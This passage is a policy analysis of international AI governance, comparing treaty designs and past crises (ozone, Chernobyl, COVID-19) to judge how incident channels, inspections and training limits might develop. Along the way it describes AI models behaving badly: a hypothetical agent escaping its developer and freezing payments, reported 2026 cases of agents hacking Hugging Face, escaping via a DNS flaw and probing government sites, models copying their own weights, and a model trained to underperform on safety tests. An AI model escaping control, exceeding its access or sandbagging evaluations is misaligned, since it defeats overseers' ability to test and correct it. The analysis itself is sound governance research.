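Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in American arms agreements since 1945. The 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels but let both countries add missiles on submarines. The next agreement, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Later treaties made real cuts, but Downs and colleagues doubt that these count as deep, because the Soviet political system was collapsing. That explanation fits the treaties of the 1990s better than the 1987 treaty on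 intermediate-range missiles, signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Under that treaty, each country's inspectors visited the other's missile sites from 1988, 25 years after the two governments set up their hotline. Intrusive inspection can therefore follow a modest first step, though the hotline probably contributed much less than the change of leadership in Moscow.

Trade rules came to demand much more of governments over time, and enforcement grew stronger too. Under the original world trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they cut more trade barriers and made rulings and retaliation almost automatic. Downs and colleagues think the deeper cuts would have been impossible without the stronger enforcement. If so, governments that have practiced with modest functions must still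 make the hardest decision, which is whether to let an outside body rule against them.

### Starting broad or starting strict

Supporters of gradual treaties often recommend a design that Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, summarises in four rules: admit nearly every state, keep the first obligations soft, decide by near-unanimity, and settle problems by negotiation instead of punishment. States are then supposed to learn from each other and come to want stronger obligations. The UN's dialogue on AI follows this design closely, since it includes all 193 member states, imposes no obligations and aims for "common understandings".

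To test the design, Downs and colleagues took 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Fourteen had all four features. Seven others began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted more states. They estimated the depth of each agreement by comparing members' behaviour when they signed it with later accounts of its effects. The median strict agreement was 53% deeper than the median broad one, and nearly a third of the broad agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. Membership of the strict agreements also grew by an average of 308%. Downs, Danish and Barsoom developed the critique in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000) and remained sceptical that broad, soft agreements reliably deepen.

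These figures are suggestive at best, because seven agreements are very few and Downs calls the depth scale relatively crude. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the number of members, but states that accept strict rules at the outset probably care more about the problem, which could explain both the rules and the results.

Other research is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, had the most effect on trade when they had the fewest members. Gilligan (2004) argues that broad membership and deep commitments conflict only if every member must adopt the same policy. An AI treaty could avoid that conflict by placing heavier duties on countries with frontier developers. This would help bring in countries such as Kenya or Estonia, but the United States and China would still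 want equal limits on each other.

Judging treaties by compliance can also make strict ones look worse than they are. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* points out that a state may break a demanding rule and still behave better than it would have without it. A duty to report all serious AI incidents would be useful even if governments reported only half of them. Partial compliance with a limit on dangerous training is less reassuring, because one secret run could defeat the limit's purpose.

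Downs adds the condition that a small, strict group must be able to achieve something without the states it leaves out. In AI, the United States and China could meet that condition by themselves, so they could start with real checks on each other and invite other countries later.

### Ozone, climate and biological weapons

The ozone treaties are the best example of a modest start that led to strong rules. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research and exchange data but accepted no limits on any chemical. In September 1987 the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Amendments in 1990 turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

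It is less clear that the convention caused the protocol. Two months after the Vienna signing, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Downs emphasises that large American chemical companies developed acceptable substitutes, which gave them a reason to lobby for a ban. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, whom Downs and colleagues cite, concluded that the protocol mostly formalised cuts that polluters were already willing to make. That criticism fits the early cuts better than the later phase-out, which also covered poorer countries and needed an international fund to help them pay for it.

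Even this success did not lead to an international inspectorate. Governments report their own CFC figures, and scientists can check for cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they discovered that someone was releasing a banned CFC, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China. The ozone treaties show that a legal duty can grow quickly from a modest start, but they provide little evidence about whether outsiders' access grows with it.

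Climate policy had a stronger scientific start but achieved less. Governments created the IPCC in 1988 and agreed on the UN climate convention in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for industrial countries, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, 2020). The United States never ratified it. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left, rejoined, and left again in January 2026.

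Under the Paris Agreement, countries are supposed to make stronger pledges every few years. Sachs (2019) examines the idea that peer pressure will drive this "ratchet" and considers what would happen if the agreement collapsed. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. The IPCC gave governments shared facts, but this did not make it cheap to give up coal and oil.

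The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons completely but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. From 1986 members promised to exchange information each year about laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many sent nothing. In 1995 they began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, although members had by then had almost three decades to build trust. The convention still has no inspectorate.

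| | Ozone | Climate | Biological weapons | AI training limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Cheap by the late 1980s | Cheap only recently, for some uses | Nuclear weapons, for states that had them | None |
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Nearly every economy | Any capable laboratory | A few chipmakers and developers |
| Outside checks | Measurements of the air | Energy data and satellites | Very difficult | Partly possible for chips, not yet for their use |
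| United States | Led the effort | Changed its position repeatedly | Rejected the protocol | Rules out mandatory licensing at home |

Three cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, especially as the conditions affect each other. For example, cheap substitutes helped the United States to lead on ozone, and it rejected the weapons protocol partly because laboratories were hard to check. Like ozone-depleting chemicals, AI has few producers, but it lacks the other two advantages that made the Montreal Protocol easy to accept. Nothing yet gives a company the benefits of a frontier model without the training, and the leading state is opposed.

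Governments can sometimes make compliance easier to check by regulating something more visible. From 1954 they limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and tankers discharged from 3 to 30 times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector in port can see. According to research by Ronald Mitchell that Downs and colleagues discuss, compliance became almost perfect, partly because a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. For AI, this favours rules about chips, which inspectors can count, over rules about what developers intend to do with them.

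### Which functions prepare the way for others

A training council that approved runs in stages could use the institutes' agreed tests to measure each checkpoint. But the network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and the council would have to decide which score was too dangerous. A common test also works less well once the result has consequences. Institutes now have little reason to distort a score, but a company that might lose a training run would have a strong reason to train its model to do badly on the test.

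An agreement could similarly use incident definitions to set when inspectors may act. It might, for example, allow a visit after any event in which a model copied its own weights. The International Health Regulations, however, have had a detailed definition of a reportable event since 2005 and still give the WHO no right to enter a country. Adding that right might also reduce reporting, because a government that expected an inspection after every report would interpret the definition narrowly.

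Joint testing trains people who could later inspect weights, but participants in the 2025 exercises learned very little about protecting a rival's secrets because they worked mostly on models that anyone could download. Britain's work on unreleased American models is better preparation, though it involves only close allies.

The strongest link is between chip declarations and on-site inspection, because inspectors need a declared number to check, and a gap in the records would give governments a specific reason to send them. But none of the functions that governments have accepted requires a chip registry. The modest functions now in use therefore mostly prepare governments for better tests and faster warnings, and much less for inspections or limits.

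Modest functions could also become a substitute for intrusive ones. A government under pressure to act on AI can point to its seat in a dialogue or its new hotline, and voters may not notice how little either can do. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective central institution may block better efforts if it survives. The Paris Call could have this effect if companies used their promise of alerts to argue against a law with deadlines.

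### Refusing the first step

A government that believes modest functions lead to intrusive ones may refuse a modest function for that reason. Suppose it values incident alerts at 3 units, their direct cost is 1, and an inspection regime would cost it 50. On their own, the alerts are worth accepting, with a net gain of 2. But if joining raises the chance of the inspection regime by more than 4 percentage points, the expected loss exceeds that gain, and refusal is reasonable.

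Some American objections to the UN's scientific panel seem to follow this logic. Any later step would still need American consent, but that can be hard to withhold after years of meetings.

Countries with less to lose may strengthen the fear that modest functions lead to intrusive ones. In *Dynamic environmental agreements and lower income countries*, Böhmelt (2026) argues that poorer countries often have incentives to strengthen environmental treaties by amendment. Many developing countries likewise want the UN's AI process to lead to comprehensive frameworks, whose restrictions would fall mainly on the United States and China. When supporters describe the panel as a first step, they give those two governments another reason to be careful about it.

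Governments can reduce the fear by writing limits into the first agreement, such as a narrow mandate or an expiry date. The UN panel's resolution sets some limits of this kind by excluding military AI and ruling out prescriptive advice. In September the United States kept chip export controls out of its talks with China and got an incident channel. Such limits make an agreement easier to accept but less likely to prepare the way for later ones.

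### Thirty months from Vienna to Montreal

Even the quickest of the three histories was slow compared with AI progress. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, the length would double just over eight times in 30 months, the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. It would grow about 320-fold, from 27 hours to roughly four years of full-time work.

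The trend may slow down or speed up, so this comparison of speeds is not a forecast. It still points to a serious problem with requiring each function to prove itself before governments discuss the next. Negotiations on biological weapons inspections failed after more than six years. Harack and colleagues thought states would need five years of serious work before they could verify rules on data-centre computation. If that work starts only after an incident channel has earned both governments' trust, the rules may arrive long after the models they were meant to cover.

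Governments could instead develop verification tools while they practise the modest functions, without promising to use the tools. They could also keep the number of negotiating countries small. Cihon and colleagues report that 19 countries needed 8 months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, while 125 countries that began negotiating in 1986 needed 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Two governments that both wanted an agreement might reach one faster still, but even eight months is long enough for two doublings.

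## Whether a major AI crisis would change what states accept

Negotiations that add one function at a time may be too slow for AI, but a disaster might speed them up. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that rapid progress on international rules may become possible only when governments and companies can no longer ignore the consequences of inaction. Although they do not wish for a crisis, they want governments to prepare for one, because officials then decide faster and opponents find it harder to block an agreement.

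### What the argument assumes

Suppose an AI agent escapes from its developer and freezes card payments in the United States and China for a week. Five things would have to be true for this to persuade both governments to admit inspectors to their data centres.

| The argument assumes that | It fails if |
|---|---|
| Investigators can clearly trace the harm to AI | They cannot tell whether a model, its user or ordinary faulty software was responsible |
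| The harm strikes or frightens the states where the main developers are based | It happens elsewhere, or it hurts one rival and helps the other |
| Refusing oversight now looks costlier than accepting it | Governments think they can fix the problem at home |
| A workable scheme is ready | Negotiators have no draft, or inspectors have no reliable tools |
| The moment lasts long enough to ratify an agreement | Public attention moves on, or a new government takes office |

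The third assumption is about how a government weighs its options. Suppose it would lose 50 units of sovereignty by accepting inspections and 1,000 in another crisis, and inspections would halve the chance of one. Accepting them makes sense if the government thinks the chance of another crisis without them is above 10%. It might have put that chance at 2% before the first crisis and 20% afterwards. But if new domestic rules would reduce the chance to 5% anyway, inspections would save only 25 units on average, and the government would still refuse them.

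The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant released very little radiation and did no damage abroad, so American regulators responded by tightening their own rules. The IAEA began offering expert safety reviews, but only to countries that asked for one, and governments agreed on no new treaty.

All five assumptions have to hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. They are probably not independent, since a clear cause would also help hold the public's attention, but even a severe crisis can fail to meet one of them.

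### Six agreements that followed a shock

The table shows what governments accepted after past crises. It lists each agreement's scores for obligation, delegation and access, and the time from the crisis to the adoption of the text.

| Shock | Agreement | Delay | What it added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | US–Soviet hotline, June 1963 | 8 months | A direct line between the two governments | (1, 0, 1) |
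| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on early notification, September 1986 | 5 months | A duty to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries | (2, 1, 1) |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, 1991 | Model Additional Protocol, May 1997 | 6 years | Wider access for IAEA inspectors | (2, 2, 2) |
| Financial crisis, September 2008 | Rules for systemic banks, November 2011 | 3 years | Common standards, which national regulators enforce | (1, 1, 1) |
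| COVID-19, January 2020 | Amended International Health Regulations, June 2024 | Over 4 years | A higher level of alert for pandemics | (2, 1, 1) |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic agreement, May 2025 | Over 5 years | Cooperation on prevention, vaccines and samples | About (2, 1, 1) |

The two quickest agreements both dealt with warnings. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent messages home by telegraph runner, and the ambassador later recalled hoping the runner would not stop to chat with a girl on the way, according to Lawfare. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. In both cases, a slow or missing message had obviously added to the danger, and governments could fix the problem without giving up much.

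After both the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, states stopped short of the more intrusive step. Within months of the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many inspections a complete nuclear test ban would need. After Chernobyl, states did not create an international body with power over reactor safety. Under a convention adopted in 1994, governments report on their own reactors and review each other's reports.

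Chernobyl still came close to meeting all five conditions. Its fallout crossed many borders, and scientists could trace it to one reactor. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which had published guidelines in 1985 on what to report after such an accident, so the drafters had a text to start from. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating, but governments responded only with a non-binding action plan.

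### The one case that brought in inspectors

Iraq is the only one of the six cases in which a shock led states to accept more intrusive inspections. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council forced it to admit IAEA inspectors, who uncovered the weapons programme they had missed before. The Additional Protocol that followed lets inspectors take environmental samples and visit places where a state has declared no nuclear material, often at 24 hours' notice.

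But this shock was the discovery that an existing inspection system had failed. Most of the states that accepted the protocol had already promised not to build nuclear weapons and admitted inspectors. An equivalent shock in AI would be the discovery of a hidden data centre under a treaty that limited training, and no such treaty exists.

The nuclear powers also gave up less under the protocol than other states did. The United States signed a version with a national security exclusion in 1998, and it took effect only in 2009. An AI agreement that took eleven years to take effect would apply to models its signatories could not have foreseen.

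### Control at home and standards abroad

The 2008 financial crisis spread to every major economy and destroyed more than $2 trillion of assets. Wilkinson and colleagues think the response succeeded because the harm was widely shared, the causes were well understood, capable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act fast. Governments turned the G20 into their main economic forum and created the Financial Stability Board from an existing body. Banks whose failure would endanger the global system now face closer supervision and must hold extra capital.

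This was real control over private companies, but national regulators held it. The Financial Stability Board can name a bank as systemically important and report on whether countries follow the standards, but it cannot order the bank to do anything. A similar AI agreement might lead the United States and China each to impose strict limits on their own developers, while an international body compared their rules. That would meet some of the demand for safety at a low sovereignty cost, though neither government could check that the other was enforcing its limits.

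The rules also disadvantaged countries outside the main negotiations. Wilkinson and colleagues note that developing economies suffered from the crisis but had little influence over the remedies. A country that waits for an AI crisis before joining negotiations may find that others have already chosen the terms.

### What COVID-19 did not buy

COVID-19 caused far more harm than Chernobyl. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of between 19 and 36 million excess deaths. But governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they included a clause denying the WHO any authority over national laws or policies, including any power to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates. When they adopted the agreement, they had still not finished an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them.

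The United States took no part in the final agreement and rejected the amendments to the Health Regulations in July 2025. Nearly every country had suffered, so a lack of shared harm cannot explain this. Wilkinson and colleagues blame weak institutions, competition for vaccines, and disputes over expertise and the origin of the virus. Many people also thought governments had intervened too much during the pandemic and saw the crisis as a reason to limit the WHO's authority.

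### Whether crises mostly buy notification

The six agreements only partly support the idea that states accept notification but not control after a crisis. The hotline and the Chernobyl convention fit it well, but the bank rules and the Additional Protocol do not. A better summary is that governments repair the failure a crisis has exposed, usually in a way that leaves decisions with them. None of the six lets an outside body forbid a state or company from doing something.

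Larger shocks have sometimes led states to delegate more. After the Second World War, states gave the UN Security Council power to bind every member, and six European countries put their coal and steel under a common authority. But the major powers kept a veto in the Security Council, and the Baruch Plan, presented ten months after Hiroshima, failed.

These six cases also overstate how often crises lead to agreements, because each one ended in an agreement. Three Mile Island and Fukushima produced no new treaty, and there is no complete list of disasters that governments forgot. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out conditions that a warning shot would have to meet and concludes that there may well never be one that prompts an adequate response.

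### When a crisis makes agreement harder

A shock can also start a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans concluded that they had to catch up. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that Congress put billions of dollars into education within a year, and that the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. If an AI system disabled an enemy's air defences, other governments might decide that they needed such a system too.

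A crisis could also lead states to blame each other. If the agent that froze card payments came from an American company, China might suspect an attack, and the United States might withhold the evidence to protect the company's secrets. Each government could then put its most capable models under military control, which would make foreign access to their weights even harder to negotiate. On a smaller scale, the US government's first response to a weakness in Fable's safeguards in June 2026 was to cut off foreign users.

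Simulations suggest that a major AI crisis could either change what states accept or leave it unchanged. In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, teams of players lead governments and AI companies. After 43 games, its facilitators reported that players often reached international agreements but had difficulty making them robust, and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development. The games are weak evidence about real governments, because players do not have to defend an agreement to voters or generals.

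Leaders might also act without a disaster. *Warning shots* argues that in most past cases politicians could wait because their own lives were not clearly at risk, whereas advanced AI threatens them as well. It points out that governments understood the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But that understanding led the United States to build the bomb first, so fear alone does not determine whether governments cooperate or race.

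### Accident, attack or loss of control

What governments accept would also depend on the kind of crisis. In an accident, an AI system does harm through an ordinary malfunction, for example by making the same trading error at hundreds of banks. Such an accident would create demand for incident alerts and common tests, since other countries would want to know whether they used the same system. Wilkinson and colleagues think economic and infrastructure crises affecting all the major powers offer the best chance of a comprehensive agreement. But governments could reasonably treat an accident as a product safety problem and leave training runs alone.

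A misuse attack, such as terrorists using a model to design a virus, would put most governments on the same side. They would probably want stronger safeguards, limits on publishing model weights, and joint tests for dangerous abilities. They could also act quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to freeze terrorists' assets and report on its progress. The United States and China can both veto such an order, so they could impose duties on others while protecting themselves.

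Not every attack has this effect. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues report that it disrupted British hospitals and led Britain to reform its response to cyberattacks. It changed very little internationally because no institution had authority over the problem.

Only a loss of control points directly to a need for compute monitoring and training-run approval. If a developer could not stop its own model, other governments would have reason to doubt any assurance about the next one. But such a crisis may also be the hardest to interpret. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligent system would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down in time, so any clear disaster would almost certainly come from a much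 weaker system. Officials could then conclude that the developer had been careless and that a better sandbox (an isolated environment for testing models) would solve the problem.

The crises that governments could most easily agree about are therefore likely to increase support for delegating modest functions. A crisis that justified a veto over training would probably cause more dispute about what had happened, and might come too late for an agreement to help.

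### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 are a weak test of the argument, because the incidents frightened people but caused nothing like the harm of Chernobyl. In July an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The following month OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the hack. OpenAI had also judged that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level. Anthropic had also paused some training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

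OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July were insufficient. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) explains that experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Training resumed on 1 October.

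The dates do not support the idea that the United States and China agreed to create their AI incident channel in response to the pause, although both happened in the same month. On 8 May, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) was already citing security concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason for talks. Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue later that month (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). American officials announced plans for the incident channel before the two leaders met in Washington in September (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). News of OpenAI's second pause came out only as that summit was ending.

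The July hack may still have made the channel more attractive, and concern about Mythos may have helped start the talks. No known public record shows how much either mattered. The governments chose a warning system, and the companies decided for themselves when to stop and resume. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that after the summit Trump said the United States was well ahead of China and so would not be "putting on brakes". The incidents had apparently not made refusing limits look worse than accepting them.

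Companies moved further than governments. On 9 September, Chris Lehane of OpenAI called for mandatory American safety rules and compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Lehane described the chance to act as open "for now". OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that also bind its competitors, but that does not make the proposal wrong.

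### Drafting an agreement before it is needed

If a crisis creates only a brief opportunity, governments have good reason to write the agreement beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues call such an agreement an "off-the-shelf" treaty. Its main obligations would be fixed in advance, negotiators could add or remove modules to suit the crisis, and existing bodies would carry it out. They cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft existed years before governments were ready to agree, which helped them move faster when they were.

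Their version leaves decisions on enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the treaty. That makes drafting easier, but officials would have to settle the most intrusive terms during a crisis. A draft on incident alerts could be nearly complete beforehand, but a draft on inspections that did not say who may enter, or whether the host may refuse, would save much less time.

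Governments could instead sign a treaty now with limits that apply only once AI becomes more dangerous. TIME describes one such proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which AI safety institutes would judge when systems were close to escaping human control. Developers could continue past that point if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* similarly asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits while they can still intervene.

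The sovereignty cost of a conditional treaty depends largely on who decides that the condition has been met. If each government decides for itself, it gives up little, but its rivals cannot rely on its promise. If an international body decides, governments delegate an important decision from the day the treaty takes effect, even if the limits never apply. Nobody can yet measure a risk of 0.002% a year for an AI system, so the body would have to use its judgement.

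Some Americans oppose even preparatory commitments. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but warns against letting them gradually turn into enforceable limits, which it says would let other countries catch up. It notes that the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1922 treaty limiting the size of navies also began with talks. Governments could address part of this objection by preparing texts and tools without promising to use them.

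Wilkinson and colleagues would also give AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and develop ways to shut down models quickly. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A government would still need the legal power to give that order, and a foreign government would need a way to confirm that the company had obeyed.

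A workable scheme therefore needs more than a ready treaty text. Scher and colleagues have published a detailed draft treaty on AI training, but inspectors could not carry out all of its checks with existing tools. Engineers would need years to develop some of the missing tools, and a crisis would not shorten that to weeks. Chip records are easier to prepare. If the United States and China each compiled a complete national chip registry and kept it private, neither would give up any authority, and both would have records to exchange if they later decided to admit inspectors.
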